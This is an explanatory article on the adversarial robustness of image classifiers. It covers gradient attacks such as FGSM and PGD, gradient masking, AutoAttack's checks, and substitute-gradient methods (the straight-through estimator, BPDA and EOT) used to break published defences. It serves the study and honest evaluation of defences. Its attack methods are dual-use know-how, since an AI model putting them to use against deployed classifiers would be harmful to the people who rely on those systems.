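# Differentiable and non-differentiable models: when adversarial robustness results can be compared

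## What a robustness number measures and how attacks use gradients

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input. The field took shape around 2013, when researchers found that a change too faint for a person to see could make an accurate image classifier give the wrong answer. Thousands of papers have since proposed defences or shown how to break them. Researchers usually score a defence by attacking the model and counting how many of its answers are still correct.

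The standard attacks use a gradient, a list with one number per pixel that gives the rate at which the model's error grows as that pixel brightens. Most neural networks have a gradient that attacks can use. For some models, the gradient is all zeros or doesn't exist, and an attack that fails for that reason produces the same high robustness score as an attack that fails because the model is robust.

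### What the attacker may do and know

An adversarial example is an input changed within a stated limit so that the model misclassifies it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) expresses the limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, D is a measure of distance and ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed. The definition assumes that a change this small does not alter the true class. For example, if the change turns a 3 into an 8, a model that answers "8" is correct.

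For images, D is nearly always one of three norms. Write δ = x′ − x for the change, with one entry per pixel:

- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single pixel.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), ordinary straight-line distance.
- L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of pixels with δᵢ ≠ 0, however far each one moves.

The size of a change in L-infinity, L2 or L0 can't be converted into its size in the others. Shifting all 784 pixels of a small image by 0.3 is a change of 0.3 in L-infinity, 8.4 in L2 and 784 in L0, while turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) is a change of 1 in all three.

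The threat model consists of the limit on the change and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker may see only the output scores or the predicted label, or may be limited to a fixed number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access because a designer can't count on the method staying secret. They note that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness but not the reverse. This is true if white-box robustness means robustness to the best attack a fully informed attacker could devise, but a particular white-box attack, such as following the gradient, can easily do worse than a black-box one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim, 90% accuracy under L-infinity changes of at most 0.031 with full white-box access, which could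 not be tested if any of these parts were missing.

Most of the numbers in this literature come from two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes and has 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, most of them nearly black or nearly white. The usual L-infinity limit, ε, is 0.3 for MNIST. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and its usual ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Some sources, including *cifar10 challenge* (2017), write that limit as 8 on a 0–255 pixel scale. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a plain grey square, so no classifier can be robust at that limit.

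### Robust accuracy and the median distance

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For N test images x with true labels y and a classifier f:

robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) × the number of pairs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as ε grows.

The other common measure is the median, over all test images, of the size of the smallest change that causes an error, so it needs no fixed ε. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, count an image that the model already gets wrong as distance 0 and an image on which every attack fails as infinity. Their median is then the ε at which accuracy drops to 50%, and it can be read off the same curve of accuracy against ε that gives robust accuracy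 at a chosen ε.

### Why attacks and proofs disagree

Robustness is hard to measure because the condition must hold for all δ, while an attack searches for a single harmful δ. If the attack finds one, the image counts as non-robust, whatever other attacks find. If it doesn't, there may be no such δ, or the search may have missed it. Robust accuracy as measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower but not raise.

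The public leaderboard *mnist challenge* (2017) shows the measured accuracy of one fixed network at ε = 0.3 falling under stronger attacks. Its accuracy was 96.36% under the simplest one-step attack and 92.52% under a hundred-step attack. Repeating the hundred-step attack from 50 random starting points lowered it to 89.62%. By August 2021, the best submitted attack had lowered it to 88.00%, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most that.

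A proof certifies, for a given image, that no change within ε can alter the label. To save time, most proof methods use a set of outputs somewhat larger than the set the model can produce, so they fail to certify some images that are in fact safe. The number of images they certify is therefore a lower bound on the number that are safe.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed exact robust accuracy for a few small networks. It translated each network into linear constraints plus yes/no variables, and a solver then either found an adversarial example or ruled one out. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, a multi-step gradient attack left robust accuracy at 77.30%, an earlier proof method certified 64.97%, and the exact figure was 74.21% (the paper gives these as error rates). The attack gap, meaning the difference between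 the attack's result and the exact figure, was about 3 points, even though this was an ordinary network with good gradients.

Exact computation is slow even for that network, which has only 4,804 internal units that switch on or off. The full test set took about ten hours on eight processors. How a network was trained can matter more than its size. A second network with the same architecture, trained by another method, needed 136 seconds per image at ε = 0.1, compared with 3.5 for the first, and the solver ran out of time on some images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so nobody expects a method that stays fast in the worst case. They rank models only by upper bounds on robustness, because certified lower bounds are often far below the true value.

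### From the chain rule to an attack

Training a classifier requires a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model's score for the correct label y of an input x falls relative to its scores for the other labels. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower L, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts x to raise L.

Both need derivatives, and both get them from the chain rule. A network is a stack of layers, h₁ = F₁(x), h₂ = F₂(h₁) and so on up to the loss. If Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives of layer k with respect to its own input, then for a network of K layers

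∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J_Kᵀ ∇L(h_K)

where the last factor is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. Backpropagation, the routine that every deep-learning library uses for training, multiplies this out from right to left. It is a product, so a single layer whose derivative is zero wipes out the whole thing.

Call the result g. For a small change δ the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

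Under an L-infinity limit each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The sum is largest when every pixel moves the full distance in the direction of its own gradient entry:

δ = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It raises the linearised loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). No pixel moves by more than ε, but the effects add up over all the pixels, which is why tiny changes do so much damage. The method is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

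They also argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the linear explanation. It is less of a problem for FGSM itself, which clearly works, but it is a good reason to take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

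Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does that:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π (the projection) moves a point that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. For L-infinity, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) writes the projection as a clip, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to exactly ε away. A second clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Testers usually run PGD from several random starting points in the region.

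For example, let x = (0.6, 0.4) be a picture with two pixels whose true class is A. A linear classifier computes s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 and outputs "A" when s is positive and "B" otherwise. Here s = 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the classifier is correct. Its loss is L = ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) = 0.513.

By the chain rule, ∂L/∂xᵢ = (dL/ds)(∂s/∂xᵢ). Here dL/ds = −1/(1 + eˢ) = −0.401, and ∂s/∂xᵢ is the pixel's weight, 2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so the gradient is (−0.803, +0.401) and its signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.15 and α = 0.1, the step darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, giving (0.5, 0.5). Both pixels are within 0.15 of their starting values, so the projection changes nothing. The score falls to 0.1 and the loss rises to 0.644, but the predicted class is still A.

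The second step would move the input to (0.4, 0.6), which is too far, so the clip brings it back to (0.45, 0.55). Now s = 0.9 − 0.55 − 0.4 = −0.05, and the classifier outputs B. Because the model is linear, we can confirm this result with arithmetic. A change of size ε can lower s by at most 3ε, so the smallest adversarial distance is 0.4/3, or about 0.133.

### What "differentiable" has to mean

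Most modern networks aren't strictly differentiable because they use ReLU units, which output max(0, z). The slope of that function is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, but it has a kink at z = 0, where the slope is undefined. This hardly matters in practice. An input almost never lands exactly on a kink, and software assigns a value to the slope when one does. Between kinks the network is linear, so its gradient is its true slope. Mądry and colleagues mention that ReLU and max-pooling units break the assumptions of the theorem behind their training method, but their training loss still fell steadily.

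If the two-pixel classifier rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 before computing s, the image (0.6, 0.4) becomes (1, 0) and s = 1.6. A small change to either pixel doesn't affect the rounded values, so the gradient is (0, 0). PGD started from the original image therefore never moves, and the image appears robust at ε = 0.15. But darkening the first pixel to 0.49, a change of 0.11, makes the rounded image (0, 0) and s = −0.4, so the answer is wrong. Rounding makes the standard attack fail, an effect called gradient masking, even though it also makes this image *easier* to attack (a change of 0.11 is enough, compared with 0.133 without rounding).

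A gradient attack needs a gradient that leads it towards errors. In robustness testing, a model therefore counts as non-differentiable if its input gradient is zero almost everywhere, undefined, or impractical to compute. Being differentiable almost everywhere isn't enough. Rounding, like ReLU, has a derivative everywhere except at isolated points, but the derivative of rounding is zero wherever it exists. Croce and colleagues exclude zero-gradient models from RobustBench because gradient attacks don't work on them and gradient-free attacks are weaker.

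Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, said in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." The reasoning is the chain-rule argument above. If gradients were good enough to fit the parameters, gradients with respect to the input should be good enough to find adversarial examples. The remark applies to models trained end to end by gradient descent, but not to a decision tree or a network with a rounding step added after training.

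Even on differentiable models, gradient attacks don't work automatically. In the same talk, Carlini ran a published defence's own attack code, and accuracy rose from 92% to 100% on a subset of images. When he flipped one sign so that the attack minimised the loss instead of maximising it, accuracy fell to 5%.

### Training against the attack

The same gradients can also strengthen a model. Mądry and colleagues proposed to choose the parameters θ that solve

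min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, each round runs PGD on a batch of training images and then updates the parameters on the attacked versions.

The MNIST experiments used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. An ordinarily trained network scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack tested. Accuracy was much lower on CIFAR-10, at 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack.

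They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses were very similar. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD. The exact results of Tjeng and colleagues are a reason not to rely too heavily on this conjecture, since PGD missed real adversarial examples on their networks, and missed more of them at larger ε. The conjecture also covers only attacks that use gradients, so it gives no assurance about the robustness of a model that doesn't provide them.

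The ε used in training also affects the score. Schott and colleagues compared the adversarially trained MNIST network with their own model, which rounds the pixels and then checks how well a separate generator for each digit can reproduce the image. The adversarially trained network was more accurate at ε = 0.3, the value used in its training, by 88% to 77%. But it did worse by median distance, 0.34 to 0.44, and at a threshold of 0.35 it would have been less accurate too. These figures are all upper bounds from attacks, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that their model's structure prevents gradients from being computed, which may have given it an unfair advantage.

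## Checking whether a model gives usable gradients

The first step in evaluating an unfamiliar model is to find out what gradient it returns, which takes a few minutes. The evaluator computes the gradient of the loss for a batch of test images and counts the images for which every entry is zero, then computes the gradient again for the same images. If the two results differ, the model's predictions involve randomness. The evaluator also checks the prediction code for a loop that optimises something. Finally, the evaluator takes one step of the size the attack will use and checks whether the loss rises by roughly as much as the gradient predicts.

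These checks find different faults, and the fault determines which attacks are worth running:

| What goes wrong | Typical models | Attacks that still run |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero almost everywhere, or the model has none | Networks that round their inputs or use step activations (units that output only 0 or 1); decision trees; nearest-neighbour classifiers | Substitute gradients, score-based attacks, decision-based attacks, transfer attacks; exact methods for some models |
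| The gradient is random | Networks that add noise, drop units or resize the image at random; ensembles that pick a member at random | PGD with a gradient averaged over many runs; transfer attacks |
| Prediction contains an optimisation loop | Models that search for a cleaner version of the image before classifying it | Substitute gradients that bypass the loop, a change of variables, score-based and decision-based attacks |
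| The gradient exists but misleads | Networks whose units switch on and off abruptly; some networks with an added front end | Substitute gradients, score-based attacks, transfer attacks from the model without the added part |

A substitute gradient is computed by replacing the part of the model that blocks the real gradient with a smooth approximation. Score-based attacks use only the model's output scores, decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, and transfer attacks use another model to compute the changes to the input.

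Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers have zero gradients for the same reason that rounding does. A decision tree compares features of the input with thresholds, so if a change is too small to move any feature across a threshold, the input reaches the same leaf and gets the same output. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes its label from the closest stored examples, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves the same examples closest.

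Misleading gradients are harder to spot. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, uses a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k = 1 and two units output 0.85 and 0.84. The layer passes on (0.85, 0). If a small change to the image raises the second unit by 0.02, the layer passes on (0, 0.86) instead. The gradient at the original image reflects only the first unit, so it contains no information about this jump.

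### A rounding step in numbers

For the image (0.6, 0.4), the two-pixel classifier that rounds its inputs has a loss gradient of (−0.336, +0.168) with respect to the rounded image. The rounding step has zero slope, so the gradient with respect to the original image is (0, 0), and PGD returns the same image however many steps it takes.

This classifier outputs A whenever the first pixel rounds to 1, whatever the second pixel is. Suppose the test set has ten images, with first pixels of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the classifier labels all ten correctly. At ε = 0.15, an attacker can push only 0.4 and 0.6 across the 0.5 threshold, so the true robust accuracy is 80%.

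The gradient doesn't move PGD from its starting point. If PGD starts from the original images, the measured accuracy is therefore 100%, the same as the clean accuracy. If it starts from a random point within ε, each of the two vulnerable images has a 1 in 6 chance of starting on the wrong side of 0.5. The measured accuracy then averages 96.7%, which is the model's accuracy on images with random noise.

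Restarts would soon close the gap here, because a single pixel determines the answer. They help much less on a real image. If an error requires ten particular pixels to cross the threshold together, each with a 1 in 6 chance, only one random start in about 60 million will succeed, while an attacker who knows which ten pixels to move will succeed on the first try.

SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Zero Gradients* shows the same failure in code. PGD without a random start leaves robust accuracy at 1.00, which the tutorial says could mean that the step size is too small or that the gradient is zero. Printing the gradient norm at each step shows which is the cause.

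The tutorial's remedy is to run PGD with a different loss, which can work when the zero gradient comes from the loss rather than the model. The usual cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. When the correct label's score exceeds all the others by 110, say, the other probabilities are around 10⁻⁴⁸, too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent, and the computed gradient is exactly zero. A loss computed directly from the scores avoids this. It doesn't help when the model rounds values between the image and the scores, because the gradient of any loss is then multiplied by the rounding step's zero gradient.

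### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking, a model's lack of usable gradients, can also arise in training if the model learns parameters that make its gradients point the wrong way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for the special case where a defence's design makes masking unavoidable, and distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

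Gradients are called shattered when a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability makes them missing or incorrect. For example, thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Like rounding, the encoding is constant within each level and jumps between levels, so its gradient is either zero or undefined.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at prediction time. One defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly drops units from each layer, so the gradient from one run is for a different network from the one used in the next.

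Vanishing or exploding gradients are typical of models with an optimisation loop. The defence PixelDefend searches for the most probable image close to its input and classifies that image instead. The search, written out step by step, is an extremely deep network, and the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all its steps. If each of 100 steps halved the gradient, it would shrink to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size.

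Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's paper had set for attackers. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

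For stochastic gradients, the remedy was to average. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, runs the model several times on the same image and follows the mean of the gradients:

g = (1/k) × (∇ₓL in run 1 + … + ∇ₓL in run k)

Averaging the gradient over k independent runs reduces the noise by a factor of √k and leaves the useful part of the gradient the same size. The original tests of activation pruning used only single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero, which reduced the defended model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

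Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that an attack covering more of the random choices was "computationally impossible". Expectation over Transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

If a defence uses an optimisation loop to map every image to one that a generator could have produced, the attacker can apply a change of variables and search over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels. The loop should leave images the generator produced unchanged, so the attacker need not differentiate through it. In practice the loop may be imperfect and alter them anyway, as happened with one of the nine defences.

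### Five warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest masking:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local optimum.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and has the gradient too. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed this sign in its designers' own figures: the model kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model.
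3. Unbounded attacks succeed on fewer than 100% of images. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace the image with anything at all, so every classifier should score 0%.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Trying 100,000 or more random points is a very inefficient way to search a region with hundreds of dimensions, and it shouldn't succeed where a working gradient fails.
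5. Raising ε doesn't raise the success rate. The region for a larger ε contains the region for a smaller one, so every earlier adversarial example is still available.

If a model gives usable gradients, ordinary PGD should be a stronger attack than a version that estimates the gradient from output scores. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) compared the two attacks on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Ordinary PGD was stronger on all three, reducing the smallest network's accuracy to 42%, compared with 53% for the version with estimated gradients.

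Whether the signs appear depends on how the tester runs the attack. On the two-pixel classifier, PGD started from the original image never succeeds at any ε, so signs 3 and 5 are obvious. Random starts can hide both signs. At ε = 1, each start has a 45% chance of moving the first pixel from 0.6 to below the threshold, so twenty restarts almost always find an error. The success rate also grows steadily with ε, as it would for a model with usable gradients, although the gradient is still zero. Running these two checks without random starts is safer.

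An unbounded attack also provides little evidence about small changes, because an attack can succeed with large changes and still get stuck within the ε that the claim is about. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) discusses an unbounded attack on that defence which started from a blank image, targeted the class "cat", and produced an image with cat-like features. This suggests that the attack could optimise over the defence, but, as the paper notes, only "in the large perturbation regime".

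### A masked model that passes the checks

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs of obfuscated gradients may not cover every case. Other researchers still began to use the list as a test, and claimed that a defence with none of the signs didn't rely on obfuscated gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample.

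The defence is Parametric Noise Injection, or PNI, which adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or to its layers' outputs and learns during training how strong the noise should be. Popovic and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on 100 classes from the photograph collection ImageNet, with and without PNI. Both versions used adversarial training. At ε = 4/255 the results for one version of PNI were:

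| Model and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No noise, ten-step PGD | 50.94% |
| With PNI, ten-step PGD | 60.60% |
| With PNI, ten-step PGD averaging 25 gradients | 44.50% |

PNI appeared to add almost 10 points of robustness, but with averaged gradients, the noisy network was about 6 points less robust than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues found the same pattern in all 16 combinations of network, noise type and ε they tested, although their other network, a transformer, lost only 1 to 2 points.

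The evidence that PNI passes all five checks comes mostly from PNI's original paper. The 2022 results directly test only the first check, which PNI passes. The noisy network had 71.24% accuracy under the one-step attack and 60.60% under PGD, so PGD was the stronger attack, as expected when gradients are usable. PNI is also a milder counterexample than a completely broken defense would be, because a network with 44.50% accuracy under attack still has some robustness from its adversarial training. But the apparent gain from the noise was due to masking, and rankings depend on differences of about that size.

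Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, but concede that even this may miss some cases. Their comparison with the same network without the noise is at least as useful, because 44.50% might otherwise have looked like a modest success for PNI.

### Masking in a fully differentiable model

Boytsov and colleagues took an ordinary trained classifier, froze its parameters and put a small image-denoising network in front of it. The combined network has no rounding, randomness or optimisation loop. The denoiser has a skip connection, which carries the input directly to the output and normally helps gradients to flow. They then adversarially trained the denoiser very lightly, for at most one pass through the data with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶.

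On 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, the results for a small ResNet were:

| Attack | Without front end | With front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 starts | 0% | 88% |
| Gradient attacks from the AutoAttack package | not run | 75% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from scores | 3% | 5% |
| Square Attack (uses scores only) | 1% | 1% |
| PGD that skips the front end when computing gradients | not needed | 0% |

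The attack that reduced accuracy to 0% used a simple substitute gradient. The denoiser barely changes the image, so the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient, while still testing each result on the whole model. The frozen classifier was not robust on its own, and the front end did not make it more robust.

Checking the gradient's size would not have revealed that its direction was useless. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients of a larger version and found no infinite or undefined values. Only 10% to 30% of the entries were below 0.01 in magnitude, both with and without the front end, although the front end did make extreme values more common.

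Two of the five warning signs are present here. The attacks that used only scores did far better than the gradient attacks, and accuracy under PGD stayed above zero even at ε = 1, the largest possible change to a pixel.

Adding randomness makes the masking harder to detect. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles of three such models and chose one member at random for each prediction. When the frozen classifiers had also received some adversarial training, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, run with averaged gradients and including Square Attack. A transfer attack computed on the classifiers without their front ends reduced accuracy to 18.2%, an attack gap of at least 72 points. The best entry on the public RobustBench ranking at the time scored 71.1%, although RobustBench does not accept randomised models.

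### What AutoAttack runs and when it warns

Many papers report a single robustness figure from AutoAttack, a package with fixed settings that needs no tuning for each model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with an automatic choice of step size.
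- APGD-DLR is the same method with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In the standard version it tries to push each image towards nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

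If z₁, z₂ and so on are the model's raw scores, the basic form of the DLR loss for an image with label y is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this unchanged but can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The second loss therefore still gives a usable gradient when the model's only problem is overconfidence.

Croce and Hein used the AutoAttack package to test more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found many inflated robustness claims. Among the CIFAR-10 models, one model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 71.22% to 1.35%, and that of the k-winners-take-all defence fell from 52.4% to 18.50%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 percentage points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

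When the gradient is zero, however, three of the four attacks can't compute a useful step. Both versions of APGD stay where they start. FAB treats the boundary as flat and uses the gradient to estimate the distance to it. For an L-infinity limit, the estimate is |s| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), where s is the difference between two class scores and w is the gradient of s. For the two-pixel classifier without rounding, this is 0.4/3, or about 0.133, as found earlier. With rounding, every wᵢ is zero, so the formula divides by zero.

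On a model with rounded inputs, Square Attack is the only part of AutoAttack that still works. It uses no local gradient information (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, *Square Attack*), so gradient masking doesn't affect it. The AutoAttack score for such a model therefore reflects one black-box attack with 5,000 queries, plus any errors found from random starting points, and shouldn't be read as the result of four independent attacks. The code can run each attack separately, and for an unfamiliar model the separate results are more informative than the combined one. If accuracy stays near its clean value under the gradient attacks but falls well below it under Square Attack, the gradients are masked.

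Since September 2021 the code has included automatic checks for models on which, according to Croce and Hein, the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. It prints a warning if:

- repeated runs on the same images give different outputs
- the model appears to return probabilities instead of raw scores
- the gradient is zero for some images
- the model computes gradients while making a prediction, which suggests an optimisation loop
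- Square Attack lowers the accuracy left by the gradient attacks.

These are only warnings, and the code still produces a robust accuracy. The zero-gradient check would not flag the differentiable front end, because its gradients aren't zero, but the Square Attack check should.

Randomised models are a bigger problem. AutoAttack's warning about them is easy to miss, according to Boytsov and colleagues. It can also apply to a model randomised by accident, because a network mistakenly left in training mode may keep dropping units at random. The warning recommends AutoAttack's randomised version, which runs the two APGD attacks with gradients averaged over 20 runs and leaves out FAB and Square Attack. If a randomised model also rounds its inputs, following this advice removes Square Attack, the only attack that doesn't need a gradient.

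Adding Square Attack back isn't always enough, because random outputs make it hard to measure whether a change to the image has helped. For an ensemble of three CIFAR-10 networks with no front ends and no defensive training, accuracy was 76% under Square Attack and 2% under plain PGD. Adding a rounding step to that ensemble would disable PGD as well, and AutoAttack could then show high robustness even though the model has almost none.

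## Attacking a non-differentiable model with a substitute gradient

An attacker who has the model's code can run a rounding step unchanged but use the derivative of a smooth function of roughly the same shape in place of its own. The resulting gradient is inaccurate but often good enough to find errors. Every changed image still goes through the real model, so a bad substitute gradient can make the attack miss errors but can't produce false ones. The accuracy measured under the attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, as with any other attack.

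### The straight-through estimator

The simplest case is a classifier f with a preprocessing step g in front of it, where g(x) stays close to x. Reducing an image to fewer grey levels is one example and JPEG compression is another. Because g barely changes the image, the attacker can use the derivative of a step that does nothing, which is 1. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* writes the approximation as

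∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

This is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013 as a way to train networks with non-smooth units. The tester can implement it in one line of code by computing x + (g(x) − x) and telling the library to treat the bracketed term as a constant, so the value is g(x) and the derivative is 1.

The two-pixel classifier that rounds its inputs turns the image (0.6, 0.4) into (1, 0), where the loss gradient is (−0.336, +0.168). The estimator uses this gradient as the gradient at the original image, so PGD can now update the image. With steps of 0.06, the first step gives (0.54, 0.46), which still rounds to (1, 0), so the loss stays at 0.184. The second step gives (0.48, 0.52), which rounds to (0, 1). Each pixel has now changed by 0.12, the score has dropped from 1.6 to −1.4, and the classifier outputs B.

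The first step produced no measurable change in the loss, which is typical of models that round. An attack that shortens its steps whenever the loss stops rising, as AutoAttack's APGD does, can stall on a flat stretch like this one, so it is sensible to also test with fixed steps large enough to cross it.

### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

The estimator depends on g(x) being close to x, which is no help if the awkward layer sits in the middle of the network or changes the format of its input. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, extends it to any layer for which the attacker can find a similar smooth function. In the earlier notation, with layers F₁ to F_K and derivative matrices J₁ to J_K, suppose that layer i has no usable derivative. The attacker picks a smooth stand-in and writes Gᵢ for its derivative matrix. The substitute gradient is

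J₁ᵀ … Jᵢ₋₁ᵀ Gᵢᵀ Jᵢ₊₁ᵀ … J_Kᵀ ∇L(h_K)

One iteration of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the real model on the current image and store the output of every layer.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to layer i as usual.
3. At layer i, multiply by Gᵢᵀ, computed at the stored input to that layer.
4. Backpropagate the rest of the way to the image, take a PGD step and project.
5. Run the real model on the new image and stop if the answer is wrong.

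BPDA's gradient is slightly inaccurate at each step, so it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long each took to converge.

Attacking a smooth copy of the whole model can fail because the copy's errors are in different places. Suppose the copy of the two-pixel classifier uses "do nothing" as the stand-in for rounding, and the image is (0.7, 0.95), which is truly an A. Without rounding, the score is only 0.05, and changing each pixel by 0.017 is enough to make the copy classify the image as B. The real model rounds the image to (1, 1), scores it 0.6 and keeps classifying it as A until the first pixel falls below 0.5, a change of 0.2. An attacker who stops when the copy fails therefore ends with an image that the real model classifies correctly. Using the real forward pass shows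 the attacker that the attack hasn't succeeded yet and needs to continue.

Using the real forward pass also means later layers compute their derivatives at values they actually receive. A classifier trained on rounded images may behave strangely on unrounded ones, and its gradient there may be of little use. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack didn't work at all on PixelDefend, and on thermometer encoding it was many times less effective than with the real forward pass.

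### Optimisation loops and randomness

For a model with an optimisation loop, such as PixelDefend, BPDA can skip the loop, since its output is close to its input. The alternative is the change of variables mentioned earlier, for which the attacker needs a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves alone:

x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The model's output on such an image is f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), which does not involve the loop. The attacker then runs gradient descent on z while keeping h(z) within ε of the original image.

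This reparameterisation would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST image with the nearest one its generator can produce. The attack fails on the real defence because the search for the nearest image is imperfect, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of images.

If a model has a random step that is also non-differentiable, the attacker runs the model several times, replaces that step with the differentiable substitute in each backward pass, and averages the resulting gradients.

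### What happened to the 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues' study of nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference is the best-known demonstration of these methods. Of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, the two randomised ones fell to 0%, as already told. Four of the other results are easy to set beside the original claims:

| Defence | Data | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Method |
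|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Image transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA with averaging |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

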